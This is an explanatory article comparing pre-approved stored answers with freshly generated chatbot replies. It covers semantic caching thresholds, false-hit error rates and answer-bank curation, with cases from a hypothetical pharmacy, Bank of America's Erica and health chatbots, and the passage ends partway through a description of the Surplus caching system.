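# Approved stored answers or fresh generation: a safety choice in deployed chatbots

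## What it means to send an approved answer instead of generating one

A chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of its own, can reply to a question in two ways. In fresh generation, the model writes a new reply, and nobody reviews it before the user gets it. Alternatively, the software around the model can send an approved answer, which is a text that a named person or process has reviewed and released for use before any user receives it. A system's answer bank is the set of all approved answers it may send.

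AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, observed in 2025 that most AI applications call the model for every question, even when thousands of people ask the same thing. Fresh generation is attractive because a model can take on almost any question in almost any wording. But models also hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent statements that are false, and they may answer the same question differently the second time. Approved answers can be wrong too, but someone has had a chance to find the mistake first, and the chatbot sends the approved text word for word. Storage alone ensures only that the wording stays the same. The safety comes from the review, and many chatbots send stored text that nobody has reviewed.

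### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain has an assistant on its website. Its pharmacists have approved 500 answers, and customers send 100,000 questions a month. One customer asks whether it is ok to take ibuprofen after taking paracetamol. The pharmacists have approved an answer to "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?", but a lookup that requires identical wording would not find it.

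A semantic cache gets round this. A response cache is any store of earlier questions and replies from which a system can send a reply again, and a semantic cache is one that does so when a new question is merely close in meaning to a stored one. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, describe an arrangement that they call typical of production systems. It has a static tier, the read-only part that holds approved answers, and a dynamic tier, which fills itself with replies that the model generates during use. The customer's question passes through it like this:

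1. A small model turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. The system finds the question in the static tier whose embedding lies nearest and scores how close the two are.
3. If the score reaches a set value, the similarity threshold, the system sends the approved answer that belongs to the stored question. This is a hit, and the language model never runs.
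4. Otherwise the system searches the dynamic tier in the same way. A hit here sends a reply that the model once wrote for somebody else.
5. If neither tier holds anything close enough, the request is a miss. The model writes a reply, and the system both sends it and stores it for the next customer with a similar question.

Only step 3 sends an approved answer. On the customer's screen the outcomes of steps 3, 4 and 5 can look exactly alike.

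The usual score is cosine similarity:

sim(q, x) = (v_q · v_x) / (‖v_q‖ ‖v_x‖)

Here v_q and v_x are the embeddings of the new question and the stored one. If each embedding is pictured as an arrow, the formula measures the angle between the two, and a score near 1 means that they point almost the same way. A score of at least τ, the threshold, counts as a hit, and the chatbot sends the stored answer.

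That rule doesn't involve checking the answer. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) give the example of one customer who asks how to pause a subscription and another who asks how to cancel it. The questions score as highly similar but need different answers. Similarly, a customer at the pharmacy who asks about taking ibuprofen with aspirin could receive the approved answer about paracetamol. That would be a false hit, which is a hit that sends an answer to a different question from the one the user asked. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues point out in *vCache* that a fixed threshold offers no formal guarantee against false hits.

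A system's fallback is what it does on a miss. In the five steps above the fallback is to generate, but a system can also refuse, ask the user to clarify, offer a menu or hand over to a person. The choice matters because small changes of wording can turn a hit into a miss. AWS's *Reducing hallucinations in LLM agents with a verified semantic cache* (2025), for example, demonstrates a cache of verified answers with three routes. Above 80% similarity, the system sends the verified answer unchanged. Between 60% and 80%, the model writes a reply using the verified answer as an example. Below 60%, the model writes a reply without a verified answer.

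The engineers then asked about new features of one product, Bedrock Agents, in three ways. A question that named the conference where AWS had announced them scored 0.92 and returned the verified answer in under half a second. "What are the newest features for Bedrock Agents?" scored 0.64, and the model wrote a correct reply in about 13 seconds. A request to hear about "a new feature" scored 0.53, and the model replied without help from stored answers. It described Bedrock as compute capacity for running applications, when it is a service for building on AI models, and named no new feature. The verified answer would have suited all three. The engineers picked these questions by hand for a demonstration, so the results don't show how often this happens, but a customer can't know which phrasing will return the verified answer.

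### From scripts to caches

Approved answers are older than language models. Scripted chatbots use decision trees that map each recognised input to a fixed output, so people can review every reply in advance. In *Reaching the last mile?*, a study of health chatbots under European law, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) count this control as the main strength of scripts. But scripted conversation is stiff, and it takes a great deal of scripting to cover the many ways people phrase things. They add that a chatbot that runs purely on if-then rules falls outside the EU's AI Act, while one that uses any machine learning falls under it. On that reading, the pharmacy's assistant would come under the Act if an embedding model did the matching, even if pharmacists had written every sentence it could send.

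Users don't always keep to a script. The company Nivi runs a maternal-health service on WhatsApp in several Indian states. The service sends information for each stage of pregnancy, along with scripted follow-ups. People also typed in their own questions, which the script could not answer. *MATRI* (2026) later used 781 of these questions to evaluate an assistant built to answer them.

Semantic caching for language models has a different origin. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (2026) credits GPTCache, an open-source program from the database company Zilliz, with pioneering it. In *GPTCache*, Fu and Feng (2023) give three motives, none of them safety: calls to a model cost money, replies are slow at busy times, and providers limit how many requests a customer may send. The program's page on PyPI, where developers download it, carries the slogan "Slash Your LLM API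 Costs by 10x". When GPTCache finds no stored reply that matches a request, it stores the model's new reply and then returns it to the user, without anyone reading it first.

Fu and Feng tested how often the cache picked the wrong entry. They stored 30,000 questions and sent in 1,000 paraphrases. The cache returned a stored reply for 876 of them. ChatGPT rated 39 of those hits, about 4.5%, as matching the wrong question. Fu and Feng wrote that noticeable wrong hits would be unacceptable in production. But they also listed law, medicine and finance among the fields where the cache is most useful, and proposed no review of the stored replies for any of them.

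### The range of designs

The table lists the main designs, starting with the one in which people review the most before anything is sent. The last row differs because the review happens during the conversation.

| Design | What people have reviewed before sending | At the invented pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer bank | Every word a user can receive | The 500 answers; on a miss, a menu or a pharmacist |
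| Templates (approved texts with gaps that the system fills in for each user) | The wording, but not what goes into the gaps | "Your prescription is ready at [branch] from [time]" |
| Cache with an approved static tier and an unreviewed dynamic tier | The static tier only | The 500 answers first, then the model's earlier replies, then a new one |
| Cache of unreviewed replies | Nothing | Whatever the model told an earlier customer |
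| Fresh generation behind filters | Nothing; a program checks each reply | A new reply, blocked if the check finds a fault |
| A person checks each reply | Every reply, after the model drafts it | A pharmacist reads and corrects all 100,000 |

The order of the two designs just above the last row is debatable. The unfiltered cache ranks higher here because it holds a finite list of texts that the owner can later read, correct and approve. But it doesn't check its replies, whereas a filter checks each one. AWS's *Reducing hallucinations in large language models with custom intervention*, for example, describes workflows that test for hallucination after the model has finished writing.

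Commercial products often combine stored and generated answers. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, lets some clients of its Fin assistant write fixed Custom Answers, with branches for customers on different plans. Sher, in *Using Fin AI Agent with Custom Answers*, explains that Fin sends a Custom Answer when the question is a strong match and generates a reply otherwise. If a customer's second message would trigger the same Custom Answer, Fin generates a reply instead, so that the customer isn't stuck with text that didn't help. This is sensible customer service, but it also means that a user can get from approved text to an unreviewed answer just by asking again. Intercom no longer offers Custom Answers to clients who joined on or after 19 March 2025.

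A key measure of any mixed design is coverage, the share of requests that the system answers with an approved answer, and it can be low. Singh and colleagues simulated a two-tier cache on about 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 search queries. They chose questions for the static tier that, together with their paraphrases, made up 60% of an earlier slice of the traffic. With a well-tuned threshold, the static tier answered 8.2% of the later chat prompts and 2.2% of the later searches. Adding a second model to check near-misses in the background raised these shares to 19.4% and 8.6%, assuming the model never erred. The simulation matched questions but did not examine the quality of the answers.

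Approved answers should cover a larger share of questions at a pharmacy than in open-ended chat, because customers ask about a narrower range of things, but the pharmacy would have to measure how much larger. At 8.2% coverage, its 500 approved answers would handle 8,200 of the 100,000 questions it receives each month and leave 91,800 to the fallback. At 60%, they would handle 60,000. A company could advertise "pharmacist-approved answers" at either level of coverage.

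Having a person check each reply solves the coverage problem but takes a lot of labour. If a pharmacist needs one minute per reply, checking 100,000 replies a month takes about 1,670 hours, the work of about ten people. Spending half an hour on each of the 500 approved answers takes 250 hours once, plus upkeep. Hospitals have tried checking each reply, using models that draft responses to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. Raters often judged the drafts to be as good as clinicians' own replies or better, but in live pilots few clinicians used them, nearly all the drafts needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent.

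### Stored and approved

These pilots also show that a reply can be approved without coming from a store. The opposite case, a stored reply that nobody has approved, is much more common and easier to mistake for something safer. AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* describes a help desk where three employees word the same question about setting up the company's VPN differently, and the cache gives all three the reply that the model wrote for the first. It lists the benefits as lower cost, less delay, greater capacity and consistency. But a cache will repeat a wrong reply, or one that an attacker has planted, as consistently as a right one, so consistency alone doesn't make the replies safe.

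Suppose that 1,000 of the pharmacy's customers ask the same question in a month, and that the model gets it wrong 2% of the time. If the model writes a new reply for each customer, and the errors are independent, about 20 customers receive a wrong one. If a cache repeats the first reply to everybody, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 receive a wrong reply and a 98% chance that none do. The expected number is 20 either way, so storing the reply concentrates the errors but does not reduce them on average. If a reviewer also reads the reply before its release and catches nine in ten wrong drafts, the expected number falls to 2, entirely because of the review.

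A reply generated from approved sources has not itself been approved. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up passages in a chosen collection and gives them to the model, which then writes the reply. Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested an Android assistant for maternal health from the Nigerian organisation HelpMum, whose model can draw on clinically validated material in this way. Clinicians accepted 147 of 150 test replies. But in a comparison of 74 questions with and without the validated passages, the passages improved 11 replies and made four worse. Another seven scored lower for no clear reason, and the remaining 52 were comparable. The clinicians had reviewed the library and a sample of the output, but a mother who asks something new receives a reply that none of them has read.

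Prompt caching, which OpenAI and other providers offer, saves the model's internal computation for the opening part of a prompt, so that later requests with the same opening cost less. The model still writes a new response every time, so prompt caching doesn't involve storing or approving replies.

Even a tier's label can mislead. In the scheme that Singh and colleagues propose, the background model copies approved answers into the dynamic tier and files them under new questions. The answers have been reviewed, but only a model has judged that they fit the new questions. The static tier needs the same scrutiny, because Singh and colleagues say its answers may come from a larger model, human review, or both. If a larger model wrote them and no named person or process released them, they are unapproved even though the tier is read-only.

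## How an answer bank is written, approved and maintained by its owners

The owner of an answer bank usually starts with questions that people have already asked. At the invented pharmacy, an analyst takes a month of chat logs, removes names and prescription numbers, and groups the questions by intent, meaning what the customer wants to know or get done. "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?" and "is nurofen ok on top of panadol" share an intent, so one answer can serve both. The analyst ranks the intents by frequency, and the pharmacists write answers to the most common ones first.

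Bank of America did something similar for Erica, the assistant in its mobile app. In the 2026 Banking Transformed podcast episode *What 3.2 Billion AI Conversations Taught Bank of America*, Jorge Camargo, the bank's head of digital platforms, said that about 700 topics cover everything in consumer banking. With that list, the bank could look for the employees who knew most about each topic.

Grouping questions by intent already involves a safety judgement. If the analyst files "ibuprofen with aspirin" under the same intent as a question that needs a different answer, the pharmacist will approve an answer that is correct for one question, and customers who ask the other will get the wrong answer.

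### From draft to release

A pharmacist drafts each answer from a source such as the medicine's leaflet. The research organisation IDinsight built its helpline software, Ask A Question, around this step. Ravinutala (2024) explains in *Why "Ask A Question"?* that owners must turn their documents into short texts called content cards. The software sends back, word for word, the five cards that best match a question. For MomConnect, a South African service for pregnant women and new mothers, health professionals vetted the cards and the government approved them.

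Sending cards unchanged rules out hallucination in the reply. It does not guarantee complete safety, although Ravinutala claims it does, because a card can still be outdated or answer a different question from the one the user asked. Owners can read users' complaints about outdated and confusing cards on the software's dashboard. An owner can also turn on model-written summaries by changing one setting, after which users receive text that nobody has approved.

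Next, someone reviews the draft, preferably not the person who wrote it. At the pharmacy, a second pharmacist checks the facts, a lawyer checks that the text doesn't commit the company to anything it can't deliver, and a compliance officer checks it against the rules on medical advice. Some industries are legally required to get this kind of sign-off. Camargo said that Bank of America's legal, risk and compliance staff helped design Erica from the first day. He agreed with his interviewer that a project that leaves compliance to the end never gets approved.

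A review can also have stages. *What Students Actually Ask* (Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large online internship programme in India where any student could draft an answer to another student's question. An administrator accepted the draft, revised it or sent it back, and a senior administrator gave final approval before the student who had asked saw it.

But adding experts can add contradictions, as happened with CataractBot, a WhatsApp assistant for cataract patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, followed 318 patients and relatives who sent it 1,992 messages over 24 weeks. A language model wrote each reply from a knowledge base the hospital had curated, and the patient received it at once, marked as unverified. A doctor or coordinator then confirmed or corrected it, on average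 2 hours and 40 minutes later. The designers had also considered holding replies until an expert checked them, according to *CataractBot* (2024).

Patients therefore received freshly generated answers rather than approved ones, but the knowledge base behind those answers had an approval step. A senior surgeon reviewed 290 answers that other experts had confirmed or corrected, approved 205 of them and edited about half of those. In one case, a doctor had confirmed that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another doctor had changed this to two weeks. The surgeon added the second version while the first was still in use, and the assistant then told patients "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days". Sachdeva and colleagues recommend showing whoever approves a new entry what the knowledge base already contains on the question.

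The growing knowledge base seems to have helped. Experts marked 65.6% of replies as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four, although the study had no comparison group.

When the reviewers at the pharmacy have finished, they file a record with the answer:

| Field | Entry for the ibuprofen answer |
|---|---|
| Question | Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together? |
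| Not to be used for | Questions about aspirin or any other painkiller |
| Owner | The chief pharmacist |
| Source | The leaflets for both medicines, with their dates |
| Approved by | Second pharmacist, lawyer and compliance officer, with dates |
| Version | 3, with copies of versions 1 and 2 and the dates of their use |
| Next review | In twelve months, or when either leaflet changes |

Such records are hard to keep properly. The internship programme required approval for every student's answer before it went out, yet 225 of these answers are logged under a label that means "no formal approval" and only 61 under one that means "approved". For 118 answers, the logs include the name of the student who wrote the text but not the name of an approver. The administrators may have approved them all and failed to log it, but nobody can tell from the records. Gupta and colleagues recommend separate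 fields for author and approver on every route.

After the last signature, the owner releases the answer into the static tier. Withdrawing an answer should be quicker than approving it. A single pharmacist who spots an error should be able to take the text out of use immediately, keep a copy, and leave the question to the fallback until a new version is ready. This is only safe if the fallback is better than the faulty answer, which is doubtful if the model generates a new answer as the fallback.

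### What a reviewer can't see

A pharmacist who reviews the ibuprofen answer in advance can check its facts against the leaflets, judge whether an ordinary customer would understand it, and look for the usual warnings, but can't check whether it suits the person who will receive it. For example, a customer may have mentioned a stomach ulcer four messages earlier, and an ulcer makes ibuprofen risky with or without paracetamol.

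*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) measured how much a user's personal details can change a safety rating. Users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored ChatGPT's replies twice, first using only the last few exchanges and then adding a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Without the profile, about one conversation in five was rated high-risk. Adding it raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four of the conversations first rated safe were then rated unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice was among the safest kinds of advice on the first scoring and among the riskiest on the second.

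A model, not clinicians, gave these ratings, and the users were paid crowdworkers. But even the first scoring used more context than a reviewer has when approving a standalone text. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports a similar result. On a seven-point scale, advice that scored 5 without context scored 3 once the judges knew the circumstances of a highly vulnerable user.

None of this makes fresh generation the better default, because a model that can adapt its reply to the user often fails to. In the ChatGPT study, all the replies were freshly generated, and in most of the harmful cases the user's history already contained the detail that mattered.

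Reviewers can partly compensate by writing conditions into the answer, for example "Don't take ibuprofen if you have ever had a stomach ulcer". They can also read a sample of logged conversations in which the system would have sent the text. But each added condition makes the answer longer and harder to read, and reviewers sometimes remove conditions instead. A CataractBot doctor told one family that the patient could read after surgery if comfortable with their existing glasses. The surgeon who approved the entry kept the permission to read but dropped the condition about glasses.

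Missing statements are also harder to catch than wrong ones, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction close to the nine in ten errors that the pharmacy's imagined reviewer catches. But omissions were particularly difficult to catch.

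Staff can also reuse an answer in a situation that its reviewers never considered. During the Los Angeles wildfires, Bank of America already had reviewed text about its assistance programme for clients hit by disasters. Camargo said that staff quickly set Erica to offer it whenever a customer mentioned Los Angeles or wildfires, and to send it unprompted to customers in the affected zip codes. This sensible reuse worked because the bank had written the text for disasters in general, but the approval covered only the wording, so somebody still had to decide that it suited these fires.

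### Why coverage grows slowly

A few questions are very common and most are rare, so the first answers in a bank do far more work than the later ones. Suppose that the pharmacy's customers ask 50,000 different questions, and that a question's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The second commonest question then comes up half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often, and so on. This pattern is known as Zipf's law. Under it, the share of traffic that the n commonest questions make up is

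coverage(n) = H(n) / H(50,000), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

At half an hour of work per answer, this gives:

| Approved answers | Share of questions covered | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5 |
| 100 | 46% | 50 |
| 500 | 60% | 250 |
| 1,000 | 66% | 500 |
| 2,000 | 72% | 1,000 |
| 16,000 | 90% | 8,000 |

Each time the pharmacy doubles its bank, it doubles the work but covers only about six percentage points more of its customers' questions. Customers ask the 500th most common question about 18 times a month and the 16,000th about once every two months.

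The percentages are upper limits, because they assume that the system recognises every question and that one answer suits everyone who asks it. The static tier in the simulation by Singh and colleagues answered a far smaller share. Demand can also be spread more evenly across questions than Zipf's law implies. At the internship programme, 1,434 students asked 4,093 questions in nine weeks, and 114 stored entries resolved 21.3% of them. The ten most useful entries accounted for 38% of that reuse, where Zipf's law would give about 55%, and thirty entries resolved only one question each.

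Gupta and colleagues, who run the system, conclude that adding entries would bring modest gains. Their main evidence is that, of the questions staff answered without a stored entry, only 8% resembled one that an entry had already resolved. This shows that existing entries could have answered few of these questions, but it doesn't show that new entries would go unused.

At least 20.4% of the questions in their data were about the progress of the student's own paperwork, which no fixed text can answer. The programme's chatbot resolved 11 of these 833 questions. Patient-specific questions, such as "When is my surgery?", caused 29% of CataractBot's "I don't know" replies. To answer "Is my prescription ready?", the pharmacy's chatbot needs a template and a connection to the branch's records.

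### Erica and Ask Merrill

According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, the bank uses "intent" for the curated answer or workflow that a request to its chatbot, Erica, sets off. If a customer types that they want to send Jorge $20 for lunch, Erica finds Jorge among the customer's contacts, fills in a payment form and asks the customer to confirm. So the bank has often approved a procedure with gaps for the customer's data, rather than a finished text.

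All the usage figures that follow come from Bank of America, including those its executives gave to journalists. *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Erica had more than 700 responses, had received over 75,000 updates since its launch in 2018, and averaged more than 58 million interactions a month. More than half of the first 3 billion interactions (1.7 billion) were prompts that Erica sent without being asked, such as a forecast of the customer's balance. Camargo said that 35 to 40% of interactions start with a question, which would be 20 to 23 million questions a month.

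These questions are also concentrated in a few types. Bank of America's *B of A's Erica Surpasses 2 Billion Interactions* (2024) lists requests for account or routing numbers (1.7 million a month), searches for transactions (1.5 million) and help with transfers and bills (900,000). Together, these three types probably made up nearly a fifth of all questions at the time.

The bank had made 50,000 updates to Erica by April 2024 and 75,000 by August 2025. That is roughly 1,500 a month over the period, about twice the earlier pace. Camargo put the total at 85,000 in 2026. He said that the team makes adjustments every week or so, and that the changes range from handling customers' typos to launching large new features. Many of them therefore don't change the wording of an answer, but the rising total suggests that upkeep can grow even when the list of topics stays at about 700. The bank spreads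 the work by requiring any team that launches a digital product to plan how it will connect to Erica.

Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's chief technology and information officer, told American Banker that the bank doesn't let a language model answer because even the best models give hallucination-free replies only 98% of the time, and a bank can't be wrong 2% of the time in what it tells a customer. At 20 million questions a month, 2% would be 400,000 wrong answers. He also cited cost, saying a large model would be "overkill" for the short requests customers type.

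The 2% argument is incomplete without an error rate for Erica, which can misread a request and select the wrong intent. The bank's announcements don't include one. The bank says more than 98% of users find the information they need, but some of those users could have been misinformed without knowing it. CashPro Chat, the version of Erica for corporate clients, resolves about 43% of inquiries without a human, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy either.

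The argument also weakens as models improve, and the bank seems to expect this. Chief executive Brian Moynihan said in *'The data has to be perfect'* (American Banker, June 2026) that the bank keeps Erica "constrained enough to give the right answers". But he expects to replace it someday with free-form agentic AI, meaning models that carry out tasks with little direction. The bank rebuilt Erica's underlying platform for new models in 2025, according to *Inside Bank of America’s ‘build once’ AI strategy* (Lazzaro, 2026).

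The bank has introduced generative features to employees first. Bank of America (2026) announced in July that EricaAssist, which more than 18,000 customer service representatives use, would summarise why a client is calling and recommend next steps in under three seconds. The employee decides what to tell the client. Unlike the pharmacist at the desk, the employee hears the conversation and can judge whether a suggestion fits it, but has only moments to spot a mistake.

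The bank's wealth-management staff have a larger collection of answers than its consumers do. About 23,000 representatives a month use Ask Merrill, which has about 10,000 answers, some written by content creators and others taken from the bank's policies and procedures. The bank refreshes the answers every year and updates some more often. At 15 minutes per answer, an annual refresh would take one reviewer 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work. The larger collection makes sense partly because its users are professionals, who can recognise a poor match more easily than customers can.

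### Whether curation costs too much

Ravinutala, who supports curation, admits that writing content cards is more work than uploading documents for a model to draw on. Emmett Higdon, an analyst at Javelin Strategy and Research, told American Banker that Bank of America had "probably" spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the data integration behind Erica. That is an outsider's guess about the work of linking Erica to the bank's records, not of writing answers. Steven Ramirez, a consultant, praised Erica's repeatability but noted that a rigid system handles new situations badly.

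For the pharmacy, the time saved by adding answers depends on how many it already has. Expanding from 500 answers to 1,000 takes 250 hours and covers about 6,100 more questions a month. Having a pharmacist check a fresh reply to each of those questions, at one minute apiece, would take about 100 hours a month, so the pharmacy recovers the 250 hours in two and a half months. Expanding from 8,000 answers to 16,000 also covers about 6,100 more questions a month, but it takes 4,000 hours. The pharmacy would need more than three years to recover that time, and many of the answers would be out of date by then.

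Models can make more stored answers worth writing by drafting them. If a pharmacist spent ten minutes checking and correcting a model's draft instead of half an hour on the whole job, the last 8,000 answers would break even in about 13 months. Bank of America is testing this approach with Ask Merrill, where a model turns a six-page PowerPoint of rules for handling a dead client's account into a short answer to the representative's question. Salvatore Schiano, who heads client care for the wealth-management business, said a person will still review and approve the content.

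The published evidence on using models to draft replies is mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers hospital pilots in which many clinicians felt less burdened, but time savings were inconsistent and the models' drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages. Drafts for an answer bank should more easily justify the editing time, because a pharmacist edits each one once and hundreds of customers may receive the result, while a clinician has to edit a new draft for each patient.

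Drug companies keep a similar bank of prepared answers to medical enquiries, called standard response documents. Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models and other machine-learning tools could help write them. The tools extracted data accurately, but reviewers disagreed about which paraphrases were best because each preferred a different balance between fresh wording and closeness to the original meaning. A company that adopts such drafts would need to decide on that balance before its reviewers could judge them consistently.

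Some developers also let a model maintain the answer bank. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a support system in which a model compares an earlier answer with the conversation that followed, then decides whether to keep, update or delete the entries behind that answer. These entries can still count as approved, because a named process can approve an answer just as a person can. However, the model is instructed to keep an entry if the later conversation agrees with the answer or if nobody mentions the question again. Under these instructions, it would keep the entries behind a wrong answer if the user believed it and left.

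## Matching a question to the right approved answer

Reviewers approve an answer for a particular question, so an accurate answer can still do harm if the software sends it in reply to a different one. For example, taking ibuprofen with aspirin raises the risk of stomach bleeding. If a customer of the invented pharmacy asks about that combination and the system sends the approved answer about paracetamol, the customer reads a "yes" that a pharmacist approved for another question. The approval makes this false hit more dangerous because it gives the customer good reason to trust the text.

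### Why similar questions get the wrong answer

A question counts as a hit if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the nearest stored one reaches a set threshold. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The stored question about paracetamol has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the new one about aspirin has (0.6, 0.8). Both embeddings have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. This is a hit if the threshold is 0.95 but a miss if it is 0.97. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same and doesn't use the stored answer.

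Xin and Abouelseoud describe similarity between questions as the wrong thing to measure, since what matters is whether the stored answer suits the new question. They give the example of pausing and cancelling a subscription. If a chatbot treats the two requests as the same, a customer who wants a month's break could follow approved instructions that end the contract. Names, dates and quantities cause the same problem. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* reports that business data questions about different quarters can score above 0.95 for similarity, although each needs its own figures.

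Real paraphrases can score lower than these near-twins. For example, Singh and colleagues note that a system with a cautious threshold can treat "Can my dog have honey?" and "What's the word on my dog having honey?" as different questions. When Schroeder and colleagues compared 45,000 prompts with their nearest stored neighbours, the scores of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily, and the best threshold varied widely from one stored prompt to another. A single threshold therefore either accepts wrong matches or rejects many right ones.

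### Hit rate and error rate

Two rates describe how well a system matches. Over N requests,

hit rate = hits / N

error rate = false hits / N

Both error rates divide by all requests, including misses, so a cache can have a low error rate because it rarely returns an answer. Dividing false hits by total hits instead gives the chance that a customer who receives a stored answer receives the wrong one.

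Xin and Abouelseoud measured fixed thresholds on two public benchmarks that Schroeder and colleagues built, one of chat prompts and one of search queries. Singh and colleagues had used the same benchmarks in their simulation. The last column of this table is derived from the two before it.

| Traffic | Threshold | Hit rate | Error rate | Share of hits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
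| Chat | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chat | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

The chat hit rates are unusually high because a model generated many paraphrases of each prompt for the benchmark. On search queries, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 removes most of the errors but also about seven in eight hits.

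The error rates are also overstated, because the benchmarks' labels are noisy. A hit counts as correct only if the benchmark puts both questions in the same group, even if the stored answer would have answered the new question. Xin and Abouelseoud had one annotator check samples without seeing the labels. Among matches scoring 0.97 or more, they estimate that the stored answer was usable in 82% of the supposed errors on chat and 88% on search. One such "error" matched "citi double cash credit card login" with "citi double cash login credit card". With this correction, the chat error rate at a threshold of 0.97 falls from 5.2% to about 1%.

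For matches scoring between 0.80 and 0.97, the labels were wrong in both directions. On search, the annotator found that 40% of the supposed errors were usable and 12% of the supposedly correct matches were not. On chat, the figures were 12% and 4%. Applying all these shares to the loosest threshold lowers the error rate from 11.4% to about 7% on chat and from 34.3% to about 22% on search. These are rough estimates, since each share in this middle range comes from only 25 matches, but either rate would be unacceptable at a pharmacy. Comparisons between two methods at the same error rate are more dependable, since the correction for high-scoring matches changed them by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

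### A threshold for each stored question

vCache, the system that Schroeder and colleagues designed, replaces the single threshold with one for each stored question. The owner sets only a maximum error rate, δ, for example 1%. The system then works like this:

1. It finds the nearest stored question and computes the similarity, s.
2. It looks up that question's record of earlier comparisons. Each entry in the record holds a similarity score and whether the stored answer turned out to match a fresh one.
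3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the record, p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))). Here p is the probability that the stored answer is right, t is the similarity at which that probability reaches one half, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises.
4. It lowers its estimate of p to allow for how few comparisons the record holds.
5. It sends the stored answer with probability δ / (1 − p), or always if that exceeds 1. Otherwise the model writes a fresh reply, and the system compares it with the stored answer and adds the result to the record.

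The formula in step 5 produces the guarantee. If a stored answer has probability 1 − p of being wrong and the system sends it with probability δ / (1 − p), the chance of a false hit is their product, δ. With δ at 1%, the system sends an answer one time in five if it rates the answer 95% likely to be right, and every time if it rates the answer at least 99% likely to be right.

In tests by Schroeder and colleagues, vCache's error rate stayed below the limit, while the error rates of fixed thresholds kept rising as the cache filled. Depending on the setting, vCache had up to 12.5 times as many hits as the other methods or as few as 1/26 as many errors. The proof assumes that questions arrive independently from an unchanging mix and that the S-curve describes each stored question well. Schroeder and colleagues consider both assumptions natural. A product recall that fills the pharmacy's chat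 with new questions overnight would violate the assumption of an unchanging mix.

vCache's definition of a correct answer is a more serious limitation for an answer bank. It counts a stored answer as correct if it matches what the model would write now, so its guarantee limits disagreement with the model but doesn't limit how many answers are wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports a test of a rebuilt vCache on tasks where the model was right only 8 to 38% of the time. Measured against the true answers, 62 to 92% of the cache's hits were wrong, because the cache had stored and reused the model's mistakes.

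With approved answers, the same rule would judge reviewed text against unreviewed text. If the model were wrong about ibuprofen, the system would record the pharmacists' correct answer as an error and send it less often. A pharmacy that wanted vCache's guarantee would need pharmacists to judge whether the approved answer fitted each question, instead of comparing it with the model's reply. vCache also counts every fresh reply as correct, so a 1% error limit doesn't cover mistakes in those replies.

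### What the guarantee costs in hits

vCache never sends a stored answer until the record for that question holds at least four comparisons. Under the Zipf pattern assumed for the pharmacy, the answer to the 500th commonest question would come into use after about a week, and the answer to the 16,000th only after eight months. Until then, customers who ask that question get a fresh reply even though an approved answer exists.

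Measured hit rates for vCache under a 1% limit differ widely. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) reports 16.4% on the chat benchmark and 3.5% on search, while Xin and Abouelseoud measured 1.2% and 0.8%. Both teams checked their versions against the official code, and neither paper addresses the gap. The teams fed in the questions in different orders, which may explain part of it. Xin and Abouelseoud attribute their low rates to paraphrases of one question being spread across many stored entries, few of which collect four comparisons. That should matter less in an answer bank, where the owner can attach all the comparisons for one approved answer to a single record.

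Better similarity scores can recover some hits. *MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but splits each prompt into segments and compares several embeddings instead of one. It had more hits than vCache under the same limit, but it needs a trained model to split the prompts. When Cui and colleagues ran it on search queries with a 1% limit, the hit rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.2%.

### Spending an error budget

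Cui and colleagues treat the limit as a budget for the whole stream of requests rather than for each question. If 1% of all requests may end in a false hit, the system can send very safe matches freely and use what remains of the budget on riskier ones. They found that vCache used only 12 to 55% of its allowance on three shuffled benchmarks. Their own system, Surplus, tries to use more of it in four ways:

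- It pools the records of paraphrases, so that a newly stored question doesn't start without evidence.
- It ranks possible hits by estimated risk and sends stored answers only for the safest groups, adding riskier ones while the estimated total stays within the budget.
- It diverts a random fifth of the requests it would have answered to the model, as an audit. Each wrong match that an audit finds stands for about four that went out unaudited.
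- It keeps a running total of estimated errors and becomes stricter when the total runs ahead of the budget.

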